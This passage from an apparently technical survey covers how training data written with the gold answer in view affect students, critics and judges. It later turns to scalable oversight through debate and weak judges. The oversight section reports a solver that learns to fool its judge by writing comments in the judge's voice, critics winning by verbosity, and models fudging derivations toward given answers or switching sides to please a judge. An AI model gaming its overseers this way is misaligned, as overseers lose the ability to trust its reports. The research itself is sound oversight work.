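Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, replaced the reference with the worked solution to a different problem and told the teacher that it was not a hint. On the three competitions, the unrelated solution did about as well as the correct reference for Qwen3-1.7B (41.2% versus 40.5%) and better for the larger models. They then used the 4B model, with thinking off for both student and teacher, to find out what in the added text mattered. Accuracy, averaged over the competitions, was as follows.

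| What the teacher had besides the problem | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| (Original model, no training) | 18.7% |
| Nothing | 0.8% |
| The correct final answer | 15.3% |
| The correct reference solution | 23.1% |
| Worked solutions to other maths problems | 26.1% |
| The same worked algebra problem every time | 28.5% |
| That algebra problem with an error and a wrong answer | 29.6% |
| The sum 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
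| Worked physics problems | 15.9% |

A worked mathematics solution helped even when it was irrelevant and wrong, so the student can't have been learning the solution's content. A teacher with no extra text and the same settings as the student starts out almost identical to it and should have little to teach it, yet that student nearly stopped solving problems. The training procedure seems unstable, and some contexts seem to stabilize it. Students wrote 19,029 tokens on average when the teacher was given the sum 1 + 1, compared with 6,428 for the algebra problem. Those trained with physics examples often fell into endless repetition. A good worked solution may help partly by keeping the student's writing orderly until it reaches an answer. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be chance.

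Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, ran a similar comparison, as did Adhinarta and colleagues. All three groups have results for Qwen3-8B on the same three competitions, with thinking off in both the student and the teacher.

| | Original model | Correct reference | Another problem's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhinarta and colleagues | 19.3% | 19.5% | 19.1% |
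| Ichihara and colleagues | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |
| Shrestha and Tessier | 19.3% | 48.8% | 58.6% |

The scores before training agree closely, but those after training differ by up to 40 points. Details of the training evidently matter more than which reference the teacher has. For example, Shrestha and Tessier used different training problems and capped each token's contribution to the loss at one ten-millionth. If their cap works like Zhao and colleagues', the loss excludes nearly every token that the teacher favours more than the student does. In that case, their gains are hard to attribute to learning from the teacher's solution.

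The correct reference does seem to help in some cases. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a clean solution or a list of key steps with one from another problem, accuracy fell by about two points. Shrestha and Tessier's smaller students, trained with a thinking teacher, did better on some of the competitions when the teacher had the correct reference than when it had none. They found no such benefit after training on science problems, where the 1.7B student did better without the reference. The solution's content can therefore explain a gain of a few points in some models, while thinking mode and the general effect of a worked example explain the larger gains.

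### What to show the teacher

A builder who still wants an informed teacher has to decide how much of the solution to show it. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the full solution and the bare answer with three kinds of short hint. A strategy names a method or theorem without applying it, which for the cubic equation might be "use the rational root theorem". A framing describes what the problem requires without choosing a method ("find all the roots and compare them"), and a category gives only the branch of mathematics and the kind of object ("algebra, cubic polynomial"). The teacher had thinking on and the student answered directly during training. The table gives average accuracy on the three competitions.

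| What the teacher had | Length in tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | – | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 39 | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 25 | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 18 | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer | – | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The smallest model did best with the full solution and the larger ones with a hint, but the margins are small. For the 4B model, the framing beat the full solution by only 15 of 1,080 sampled answers. The table also reports the best of eight checkpoints in each competition for the trained students, which inflates their scores relative to the original model's. Tian and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds for the full solution, the framing and the category, and the framing and the category both kept a small average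 lead over the full solution for the 4B and 8B models. A category gives the teacher almost no information that it couldn't get from the problem, so its good results fit the other evidence that the reference's content adds little.

The bare answer is the easiest to provide. It did less harm to Kaur and colleagues' thinking models than a full solution, and in Tian and colleagues' experiment it scored very slightly above the full solution for the two larger models. But it left Ichihara and colleagues' 4B student worse than before training. The answer alone doesn't show the steps that lead to it, so the teacher may provide little guidance on them.

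Method-level hints have worked best overall, but only by a small margin. In the C-Eval experiment that Robert and Qader describe, step-by-step hints also beat both the final answer and no help. Kaur and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes programming tools, already trains its coding agent Composer 2.5 with short hints in the teacher's input. They consider this more promising than full solutions for long tasks, but they haven't tested it.

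Error feedback is attractive because it concerns the student's own attempt. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) gives the teacher error messages from running the student's code, along with a successful attempt by the same student if there is one. Its developers reported that it beat reinforcement learning by 7.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. But they trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with half of the problems set aside.

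| Change in accuracy on new problems | SDPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 points | +3.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 | +2.6 |

On the problems used for training, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 18.4 points even on test cases that the model hadn't trained on. The student had learned to solve those particular problems, and it wrote fewer distinct solutions to them than it did after reinforcement learning. The results were similar on science questions, where the teacher's only extra information was successful attempts. Models trained with SDPO and with reinforcement learning did about equally well on the subject they had trained on, but SDPO lowered average accuracy in other areas by 7 to 17 points.

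These results are stronger evidence against SDPO than against error messages, because SDPO's teacher usually had a working solution to the programming problems too. An experiment with error messages alone would test their value more fairly. A student that can run code when deployed could get these messages itself, so unlike a finished solution, they would pass the recoverability test.

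## Testing whether data depend on the answer

The most direct way to find out whether a gold answer has damaged training data is to train a student model on the data and test the model. That requires a training run for every version of the data, so an audit can start with checks on the text, which take less compute, and leave training for last.

### Compare with an answer-blind sample

The auditor first picks a few hundred problems that the generator can solve unaided, then generates a second set of solutions with the answer removed from the prompt and nothing else changed. This set is the baseline for most later checks. Without it, the auditor can mistake the generator's ordinary habits for effects of seeing the answer. For example, reasoning models often name a likely answer early and then verify it. In another of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, 48.7% of answer-conditioned solutions stated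 the gold answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, but so did 36.5% of the answer-blind ones.

The answer-conditioned and answer-blind solutions can be compared by length, by how often they abandon an approach, and by whether a classifier that sees only style can tell them apart. A difference shows that the answer changed the text, but not whether the change harms a student trained on it. Length can also mislead. Lee and colleagues' answer-conditioned solutions were shorter than the answer-blind ones, but the student trained on them wrote longer solutions at test time and scored worse. They suggest that the student had never learned to derive an unknown answer, so it kept writing without reaching one.

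Searching for explicit mentions of the answer catches only the most obvious cases. In *SkillFactory* (2025), a self-distillation method, the prompt for hard problems forbids any mention of the hint, and a filter removes every response that contains the word "hint". A solution to a cubic equation that begins "Try x = 4" would pass this filter even if the model took the 4 from the hint.

### Three measures of dependence

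Peng and colleagues propose three measures, lexical, trajectory and probabilistic anchoring, which range from the surface of the text to the process of writing it. To compute the second and third, the auditor needs a model with readable token probabilities. Below, q is the question, a is the answer and r is the reasoning.

The first measure is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning:

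$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_{w}\text{idf}(w)\,\min\big(n_r(w),\,n_a(w)\big)}{\sum_{w}\text{idf}(w)\,n_a(w)}$$

The sums run over content words w that appear in the answer but not in the question. n_r(w) and n_a(w) are the number of times w occurs in the reasoning and in the answer, and idf(w) gives rare words more weight. Peng and colleagues designed this score for answers that are full chat responses. It is useless for the clips problem because every complete solution contains "72" and scores 1. For short answers, where the answer first appears in the reasoning is more informative.

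The second measure is the drop in next-token uncertainty when the answer is visible. Entropy expresses this uncertainty in bits, as H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v) over all possible next tokens v. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain token has none. The measure averages the drop over the T tokens of the reasoning:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid q, r_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot\mid q, a, r_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

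If the average uncertainty is 1.2 bits without the answer and 0.7 with it, the score is 0.5 bits per token. To save computation, Peng and colleagues checked only five positions in each text, from 10% to 90% of the way through.

The difference in entropy between the answer-hidden and answer-visible cases can miss a change in which token is most likely. Suppose the next token after "Try x =" is "1" with probability 0.9 and "4" with probability 0.1 when the answer is hidden, and these probabilities swap when it is visible. The entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases, so the difference is zero. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 2.5 bits and would reveal the change, so it is worth computing both.

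The third measure asks how far the reasoning makes the answer predictable. Let s(a | q) be the answer's average surprisal per token, meaning −log₂ of its probability, given only the question. Then

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{s(a\mid q) - s(a\mid q, r)}{s(a\mid q)}$$

with negative values set to zero. If the surprisal falls from 4 bits to 1 once the model has read the reasoning, the score is 0.75.

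Valid reasoning also makes an answer predictable, so a high score doesn't prove harm. After "48 / 2 = 24" and "48 + 24 =", almost any model will assign 72 a high probability, as it should. For a maths solution, a low score is more worrying because it suggests that the steps don't lead to the answer. Peng and colleagues' average scores were only about 6%, because no reasoning can make the exact wording of a long chat response predictable.

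Text can also score high without stating the answer. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), removing every sentence that declared the answer barely reduced how much the reasoning helped a second model. When the cues pointed to a wrong answer, that model followed them only 6% to 8% of the time. A strong scoring model causes a different problem, because if it can already answer the question without the reasoning, the reasoning has little surprisal left to remove.

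### Telling the model to hide the answer

Many builders try to prevent rationalization by instructing the model not to reveal the answer. Peng and colleagues tested a prompt that repeats three times that the explanation must not state or hint at the solution. A harsher version adds that any leak will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler". The researchers took requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and used polished responses by the large model Qwen3-Max as the answers. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 then wrote reasoning for each response. The table rescales the three measures so that 50 is the midpoint of the four methods and higher scores mean more dependence on the answer.

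| Instruction to the generator | Answer words in the reasoning | Drop in uncertainty | Predictability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide it, with the threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The hiding prompts slightly reduced word overlap with the answer but increased dependence on it during writing by about 10%. An auditor who only counted answer words would have concluded that the prompts helped. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have to keep track of the answer at every token to avoid revealing it. They compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. They list ways to test this explanation inside the model, such as measuring its attention to the answer, but leave them to future work.

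The evidence that hiding makes dependence worse is weaker than the table suggests. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B, the increase was only about 2%. An earlier version of the paper used a different second measure, based on how evenly uncertainty was spread over the text. With a corrected baseline, that measure showed no increase for the ordinary hiding prompt. Peng and colleagues dropped it, partly because it varied with the length of the text. Two judge models also disagreed, with Claude Opus 4.6 rating the reasoning from the hiding prompt as slightly more answer-driven than neutral reasoning and GPT-5.4 rating it as slightly less so.

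It is safer to conclude that such prompts don't remove the dependence. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) independently supports this. Models told to avoid a concept largely stopped naming it, but their text stayed closer to the concept than text from prompts that never mentioned it.

### Writing an outline first

Peng and colleagues' remedy, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, gives the generator an outline to follow instead of the answer. The generator sees the question and the answer and writes the outline first. Each line has one of eight labels (plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarise, backtrack, reflect or branch) and a short description of the operation without its result. For the cubic equation, a line might read "infer: test the possible whole-number roots in order", but not "infer: test x = 4". The generator then writes the full reasoning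 from the outline, one paragraph per line.

The outlines reduced all three measures. To rule out that the reasoning had just become vague, Peng and colleagues had a judge check whether it still aimed at the same kind of response as the answer. It did in 98.9% of cases with the outlines and 99.6% with the neutral prompt.

They then trained students on 100,000 examples of each kind. In another version, they fine-tuned the generator to write outlines more reliably. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. In ArenaHard, a judge model scores responses to open-ended requests, and MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps to instructions over a long conversation.

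| Training data | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide it, with the threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Outline first, fine-tuned generator | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

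Outlines beat both kinds of hiding prompt on every test. Finishing the outline before starting the reasoning also seems to matter. When Peng and colleagues mixed the two, the best ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2.

Even the best student scored 26 points below the original model on AIME. Peng and colleagues attribute much of this drop to reasoning that the generator wrote with the answer in view. But the training data came from chat requests with little competition maths, and the table has no student trained on answer-blind reasoning, so the subject matter could be the cause. In a smaller ArenaHard test with 16,000 examples, answer-blind reasoning scored 45.2, compared with 44.0 for the neutral prompt, 48.2 for outlines and 55.1 for outlines from the fine-tuned generator. Showing the answer therefore did little harm on open-ended requests, and it helped when combined with an outline.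 Part of the gain from the fine-tuned generator may come from its training on reasoning by the stronger Qwen3-Max.

The method also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is independent of the answer, because the generator still sees the answer while writing it, and Peng and colleagues' bound covers only what the outline can carry. That bound is loose for short answers. An outline of ten lines, each with one of eight labels, can carry up to 10 × log₂ 8 = 30 bits, while a whole number from 1 to 100 needs fewer than 7, so the sequence of labels could in principle encode the answer 72 without any line mentioning it. When Peng and colleagues measured how predictable the answer was at several points in the text, reasoning from outlines revealed less of it by the end than the neutral kind did, but more in the first quarter.

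*CoTranslator* (2026) rewrites answer-conditioned reasoning as forward reasoning. Students trained on the rewritten text had higher average accuracy than students trained on text from a hiding prompt, in models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from two families. A hiding prompt is a weak baseline, though, so data generated without the answer would be a better comparison.

### Give the generator a wrong answer

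An auditor without access to token probabilities can replace the gold answer in the prompt with a wrong one. For the clips problem, the generator would get 144 instead of 72, with the same instructions as in production. If it still derives 72 and points out the mismatch, its reasoning depends mainly on the problem. If it writes a fluent derivation of 144, it is fitting its reasoning to the answer it was given.

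In a third common outcome, the model solves the problem correctly and then changes the result to match the answer it was given. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, call this "correct-then-fudge". They gave Claude Sonnet 4 wrong answers to create realistic pupil errors for testing tutoring systems. In one problem, Julia has a package of plastic spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3, and ends up with 12. The model set up x − 3 + 5 = 12 and correctly found x = 10. It then added that Julia had used 3 of her original spoons, so the package held 10 − 6 = 4, the answer it had been given. In ordinary data, where the given answers are right, this behavior would be invisible whenever the model's own derivation already reached the gold answer.

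A judge model rated 26,584 attempts on how realistic they were as pupil errors. It gave 67.3% full marks and 23.8% the lowest mark, mainly for fudged or incoherent reasoning. Ikram and colleagues had asked the generator for a plausible mistake, so these figures show what it can do when asked. An ordinary prompt might produce fewer fluent errors.

They also removed the final answer from each text and had a second model continue from the flawed steps. It reached the intended wrong answer in only 42.9% of cases, so many texts that looked convincing didn't lead to their conclusions. Some of the shortfall came from the second model, a small one that they had fine-tuned for this task and that matched the expected answer 70.2% of the time in a separate test. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, did worse in this role because it corrected the mistakes and reached the true answer about 70% of the time.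 Such corrections would also make this check unreliable on ordinary data, since a strong model can reach the gold answer despite bad steps.

Results also depend on the prompt and the subject. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) gave three models hints and looked for reasoning that bent towards the hinted option. Such reasoning was most common when a model was asked to explain an answer already in its reply, and least common when the option was marked in a data tag. Hints had less effect on algebra problems than on commonsense questions. An auditor therefore can't assume that a swap result from one prompt or subject holds for another. The paper also trains classifiers on the models' internal activations to detect such reasoning, which is an option for builders who run their own models.

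The swap can be scored without judging fluency. Peng and colleagues changed the visible answer, regenerated the reasoning and measured how much its content words changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was 0.90 with the neutral prompt and 0.86 with outlines. Either the reasoning still depended heavily on the answer, or it varied a lot between runs. Generating the reasoning twice with the same answer would distinguish these explanations.

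A generator that rejects wrong answers can still fail the audit. It may reject false roots of the cubic equation but begin with "Try x = 4" when shown the correct root, 4.

### Run the critic with and without the reference

For critique data, the matching check is to give the critic a set of attempts with known errors, once with the reference and once without. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges that use references, includes a reference-free prompt that can serve as a template. The auditor should score verdicts and error locations separately, because the reference helps with them to different degrees.

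Suppose a critic with the reference rejects 95 of 100 wrong attempts and names the first wrong step in 55 of them. Without the reference, it rejects 60 and names the step in 50. The reference adds 35 correct rejections but only 5 located errors, so most of the extra critiques can teach a student only when to say "wrong". If located errors had instead risen from 50 to 80, the reference would have helped the critic find evidence that is also available to the student.

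This comparison treats the reference as the truth, but references can be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) checked a judge that was given only reference answers on 624 responses. The judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that a response is right, but a mismatch should be checked against a second source.

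Swapping the reference shows whether a judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* measures how much a judge's accuracy drops after the swap, counting a verdict as correct if it follows the reference the judge was given. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting everything. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and letting a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters think first cut its drop from 49 points to 14. Newer judges may therefore follow references more closely, even when the references are wrong.

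### Have experts check the steps

None of these checks shows whether the steps are sound. To check the steps, the auditor needs people who know the subject or, where the problems allow it, a program. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial word problems for which a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. They trained a small model from scratch on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the model's correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Just over half of these invalid solutions contained no arithmetic or formal error, and nearly all of those used the wrong quantity in some step.

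Reviewers should therefore check where each number came from as well as whether the arithmetic is right. This model produced invalid reasoning without seeing an answer, so unsound steps alone don't show that the gold answer caused them. Reviewers therefore also need answer-blind solutions mixed in with the others, without labels.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers find 12 unsound solutions in a random sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the rate in the whole dataset runs from roughly 7% to 20%. With 120 in 1,000, it narrows to about 10% to 14%. Even if reviewers find none in 100, the true rate could still be about 3%. Differences between two samples are even more uncertain. If 12 of 100 answer-conditioned solutions are unsound and 6 of 100 answer-blind ones are, the difference could easily be due to chance.

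### Train matched students

The final check directly measures the competence of models trained on the data. The builder makes three versions of the data using the same problems, generator and instructions. The generator's prompt contains no reference in the first version, the reference for a different problem in the second, and the correct reference in the third. The builder keeps only problems for which all three versions contain a solution with the right final answer, then trains a student model on each version and tests the students without references.

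The second student helps explain any gap between the other two. If it does as badly as the third, the cause may be the altered prompt rather than the reference's content. In self-distillation, this control showed that much of the gain occurred even without the right reference.

Keeping only shared problems drops every problem that the generator can't solve unaided, and those problems are the usual reason for showing the answer. A second comparison should let each version include all the problems it can cover. If the informed student does worse in the first comparison but better in the second, the benefit of the extra problems outweighs the damage to each solution, and the builder could show the answer only on those problems.

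Builders can follow Zhang and colleagues in training several students per version with different random seeds and comparing the students problem by problem. Zhang and colleagues also found that an apparent gain from applying the loss to more of each response mostly vanished when they compared students at the same point in training, so builders should fix the stopping point in advance. The size of the test set limits the differences they can detect. If two students disagree on 10% of 500 problems, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is nearly 3 percentage points. On a competition with 30 problems, a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

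Good student accuracy doesn't prove that the solutions are sound. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models trained on reasoning from other mazes solved mazes about as well as models trained on the correct reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on reasoning from other problems, and these models still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, compared with 88% for a model trained on answers alone. On longer problems with 20 operations, the models trained on mismatched reasoning scored 17%, about what always answering zero would score, while the model trained on valid reasoning scored 83%. The tests should therefore include problems harder than those in the training data.

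### Matching symptoms to causes

Each symptom below has an innocent explanation as well as a troubling one.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions state the answer early | The generator is justifying a known answer, or it always guesses early | Answer-blind solutions to the same problems |
| The reasoning makes the answer very predictable | The derivation is sound, or it gives the answer away | Expert review of the steps before the answer first appears |
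| Solutions never mention the answer early but contain no false starts | The problems are easy, or the answer guided the writing | Drop in uncertainty and KL divergence with the answer in view |
| A correct solution ends in an unexplained step | The generator made a slip, or it forced the given answer | Wrong-answer swap |
| Critiques give the right verdict but blame no step or the wrong one | The critic compared final answers, or it explains errors badly | Error location with and without the reference |
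| A judge disagrees with the reference | The reference is wrong, or the judge relies on its own knowledge | Swapped references, then a person for the disputed cases |
| The student gets worse after training | The answer shaped the data, or the subject or training set-up is at fault | Matched students, including an answer-blind one |

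## What this means for overseeing AI systems

Most of the checks above compare a model's work with a gold answer. People who oversee AI systems often won't have one, because they need help with work that nobody can grade quickly, such as a research plan, a long change to a program or a summary of a thousand pages. Researchers call this scalable oversight, where people, or weaker models they trust, have to supervise a system that does the task better than they can. Critics and judges could help, but developers mostly train and test them on mathematics, code and exam questions, where gold answers exist and oversight is easiest.

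### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

A critic's score on problems with gold answers can overstate how much it would help on problems without them. If the critic sees the gold answer during the test, part of its score comes from comparing answers. Withholding the gold answer removes that part, but the builder has still used gold answers to choose the training critiques, decide when to stop training and pick the best version. Someone building a critic for research plans couldn't do any of this. Mistakes are also easier to notice in mathematics. Doubling 48 instead of halving it gives a wrong total, while a badly designed experiment may not produce any number that looks wrong.

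A critic can also learn habits from references that it can use without them, such as rereading the problem before accepting a step. SCRIT's critic learned from reference solutions and still repaired more errors when it worked without them. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike described a more ambitious hope, that models trained on tasks people can supervise well will generalize to the rest. He had been sceptical but argued for running the experiment.

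Researchers can simulate tasks whose answers can't be checked by keeping gold answers out of training and using them only to measure the result. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did this with competition-style maths problems. One Gemini model played both solver and critic, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

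| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge that also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Gold answers | 77.3% |

The larger benefit of the critic came later in training, when it kept the solver's accuracy near its peak. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments in the judge's voice, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. This matters because a developer without gold answers can't tell when to stop training.

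But the critic had to work within a word limit. In early runs without one, it won almost every time by writing at length, which persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will usually produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics directly on gold answers. A critic learned to classify solutions accurately when its reward depended on its own verdict. When it had to convince the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or gave noisy feedback. An overseer who can't check the answer needs the critic to be convincing as well as right, so accurate verdicts on checkable problems aren't enough. They say the most critical open question about their method is whether it transfers to domains without verifiable answers.

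### When the experimenter assigns the sides

In a full debate, two models defend different answers and a judge picks one. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Many experiments use questions with two possible answers, assigning the gold answer to one debater and the alternative to the other.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, while the judge saw only the debate and a check on whether each quotation was genuine. For comparison, a single "consultant" model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

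| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. That is encouraging, but the design always gives one debater the gold answer. Each debater argues for the answer it is given, like a generator told which answer to write towards, so the judge's accuracy doesn't show whether either debater could have found the correct answer itself.

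Much of the benefit may also have come from the debaters having a story that the judge couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks and found that debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when weaker judges had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better with a debate than by answering alone.

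A newer experiment found that debate helped people without hidden information. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments in front of non-experts. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy on two-option questions rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. When the question was instead about a related point, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence that the benefit extends even to related points is weak.

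When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Human judges had more room to improve, so these figures don't show that people are better judges in general.

### When the debaters choose

When a model argues for the answer it prefers, the result depends partly on the model's own competence. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, the stronger model chose correctly on 88% of reading questions, 84% of text questions with no hidden information and 71% of questions with images.

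To see how much the choice of design can matter, suppose a judge accepts a consultant's answer 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose also that after a debate, the judge picks the right answer 75% of the time, whichever answer the stronger model would have chosen.

| Questions | Judge's accuracy with a consultant | Judge's accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter assigns sides evenly | 50% | 75% |
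| The stronger model chooses, and is right 84% of the time | 77% | 75% |
| Only those where the stronger model chooses wrongly | 10% | 75% |

The judge is equally gullible whether the experimenter assigns the sides or the model chooses, even though consultancy looks useless in the first case and slightly better than debate in the second. An overseer should care most about the bottom row, because accepting the model's wrong answers as training signals would reinforce them.

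The actual results followed a similar pattern. On reading questions, judges were more accurate overall when a consultant chose which side to argue than when a debater did. But in debates they noticed far more of the stronger model's wrong choices, while rejecting a few more of its right ones.

Even this version of debate gave the judge hidden help. The opponent always received the remaining answer, so whenever the stronger model chose the wrong answer, its opponent defended the gold one. On an open question, both debaters could be wrong. (Kenton and colleagues also reused debates with assigned sides, selecting the side that matched the model's own choice.)

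Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that guarantee in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic decided whether to agree with it, and a judge then labeled the solution right or wrong. Under the main prompts, adding the critic raised the judge's F1 score (averaged over right and wrong solutions) by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, compared with having the proposer defend its solution alone. It made no clear difference for the other two pairs. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

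The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking both conditions before relying on a critic, though five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Checking the first condition requires knowing which solutions are right, so it depends on gold answers too. Elasky and colleagues only hypothesize that the findings transfer to tasks that are harder to check.

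Letting a model choose which side to argue doesn't always reveal what it believes, either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) first recorded four models' stances on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. It then described to them a judge who held the opposite view and let them pick a side. The models often switched to the judge's side.

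The models won more debates when they argued for their original stance. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those against the model's original stance as clearer and more relevant. A developer who selects training arguments by apparent quality could therefore favour positions that the model would normally reject. These questions had no gold answers, so the experiment couldn't measure how accurate the judges were.

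### Learning to assert without knowing

Training on correct answers can also make a model's confidence less informative. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, made this argument in a talk, and Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) explains it at greater length. Suppose a training example asks for the name of the film about Han Solo and gives the correct answer, *Solo*. A model that already has that fact learns to state what it knows, but if the model lacks it, the example teaches it to make answers up, according to The Decoder's summary of the argument.

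The opposite mistake is training a model to say that it doesn't know something it does know, which can teach it to withhold information. Ideally, the training answers would match what the model knows, but the people writing them usually can't see what that is. Schulman sees the same problem when other models write the data, and giving those models the gold answer could widen the mismatch between the training answers and what the trained model knows.

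Suppose a student model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions, and the builder trains it on confident, correct answers to all 100. The training answers are equally confident whether or not the student could have answered correctly before training. If the student learns only the tone, it will answer 100 new questions of the same kind confidently and get up to 40 wrong. Checking the training data for accuracy wouldn't detect the problem, because every answer in it is correct.

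The builder could instead sample the student's answers without help, find the 40 questions it usually gets wrong, and train it to express uncertainty on those. This works only if the student can recognise similar gaps in its knowledge later. Reinforcement learning is another option, since it can reward the student for answering or abstaining according to its own chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining earns nothing, answering pays off when

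$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

where p is the probability of being right. With c = 1 the student should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with c = 3 only above 75%. But the usual right-or-wrong grading has c = 0, so guessing costs nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't fix the problem unless the reward also makes wrong answers costly.

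Schulman's argument applies most directly to facts, which a model can't derive. In maths, a model may be able to work out an answer it didn't know at the start, and training on a good solution can teach it how. Showing the answer with a neutral instruction did little harm in Lee and colleagues' maths experiment, but that is a weak test of the argument because their model could already solve most such problems.

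Critics can learn the same habit from critiques that reject a final answer without finding an error. If the problem is checkable, the overseer can catch some of these verdicts by comparing them with the gold answer. Otherwise, the overseer sees only a confident objection, which may be hard to distinguish from one based on a real error.

### Reasoning written after the answer

Overseers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of mistakes or bad intentions. This works best if the reasoning helps produce the answer. If the model picks an answer first and then writes a justification, the overseer learns little from the text about why the model chose that answer. Answer-conditioned training data contain many such justifications, although a student trained on them may still have to reason when it has no answer to start from.

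Liu, Williams-King and colleagues deliberately trained models to justify known answers in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026). They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle, with 5,000 examples of each. The prompts included the correct answer, but the target text was the same valid reasoning used to train an ordinary comparison model. A reader therefore couldn't have told the two training sets apart by their reasoning.

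Their measure of necessity tests whether the model needs its reasoning to reach its answer. The anchoring measures test how far a text depends on an answer, while this one tests how far an answer depends on the text. If p₁ is the probability of the answer after the reasoning and p₀ its probability without any reasoning, then

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\log p_1 - \log p_0}{-(\log p_1 + \log p_0)}$$

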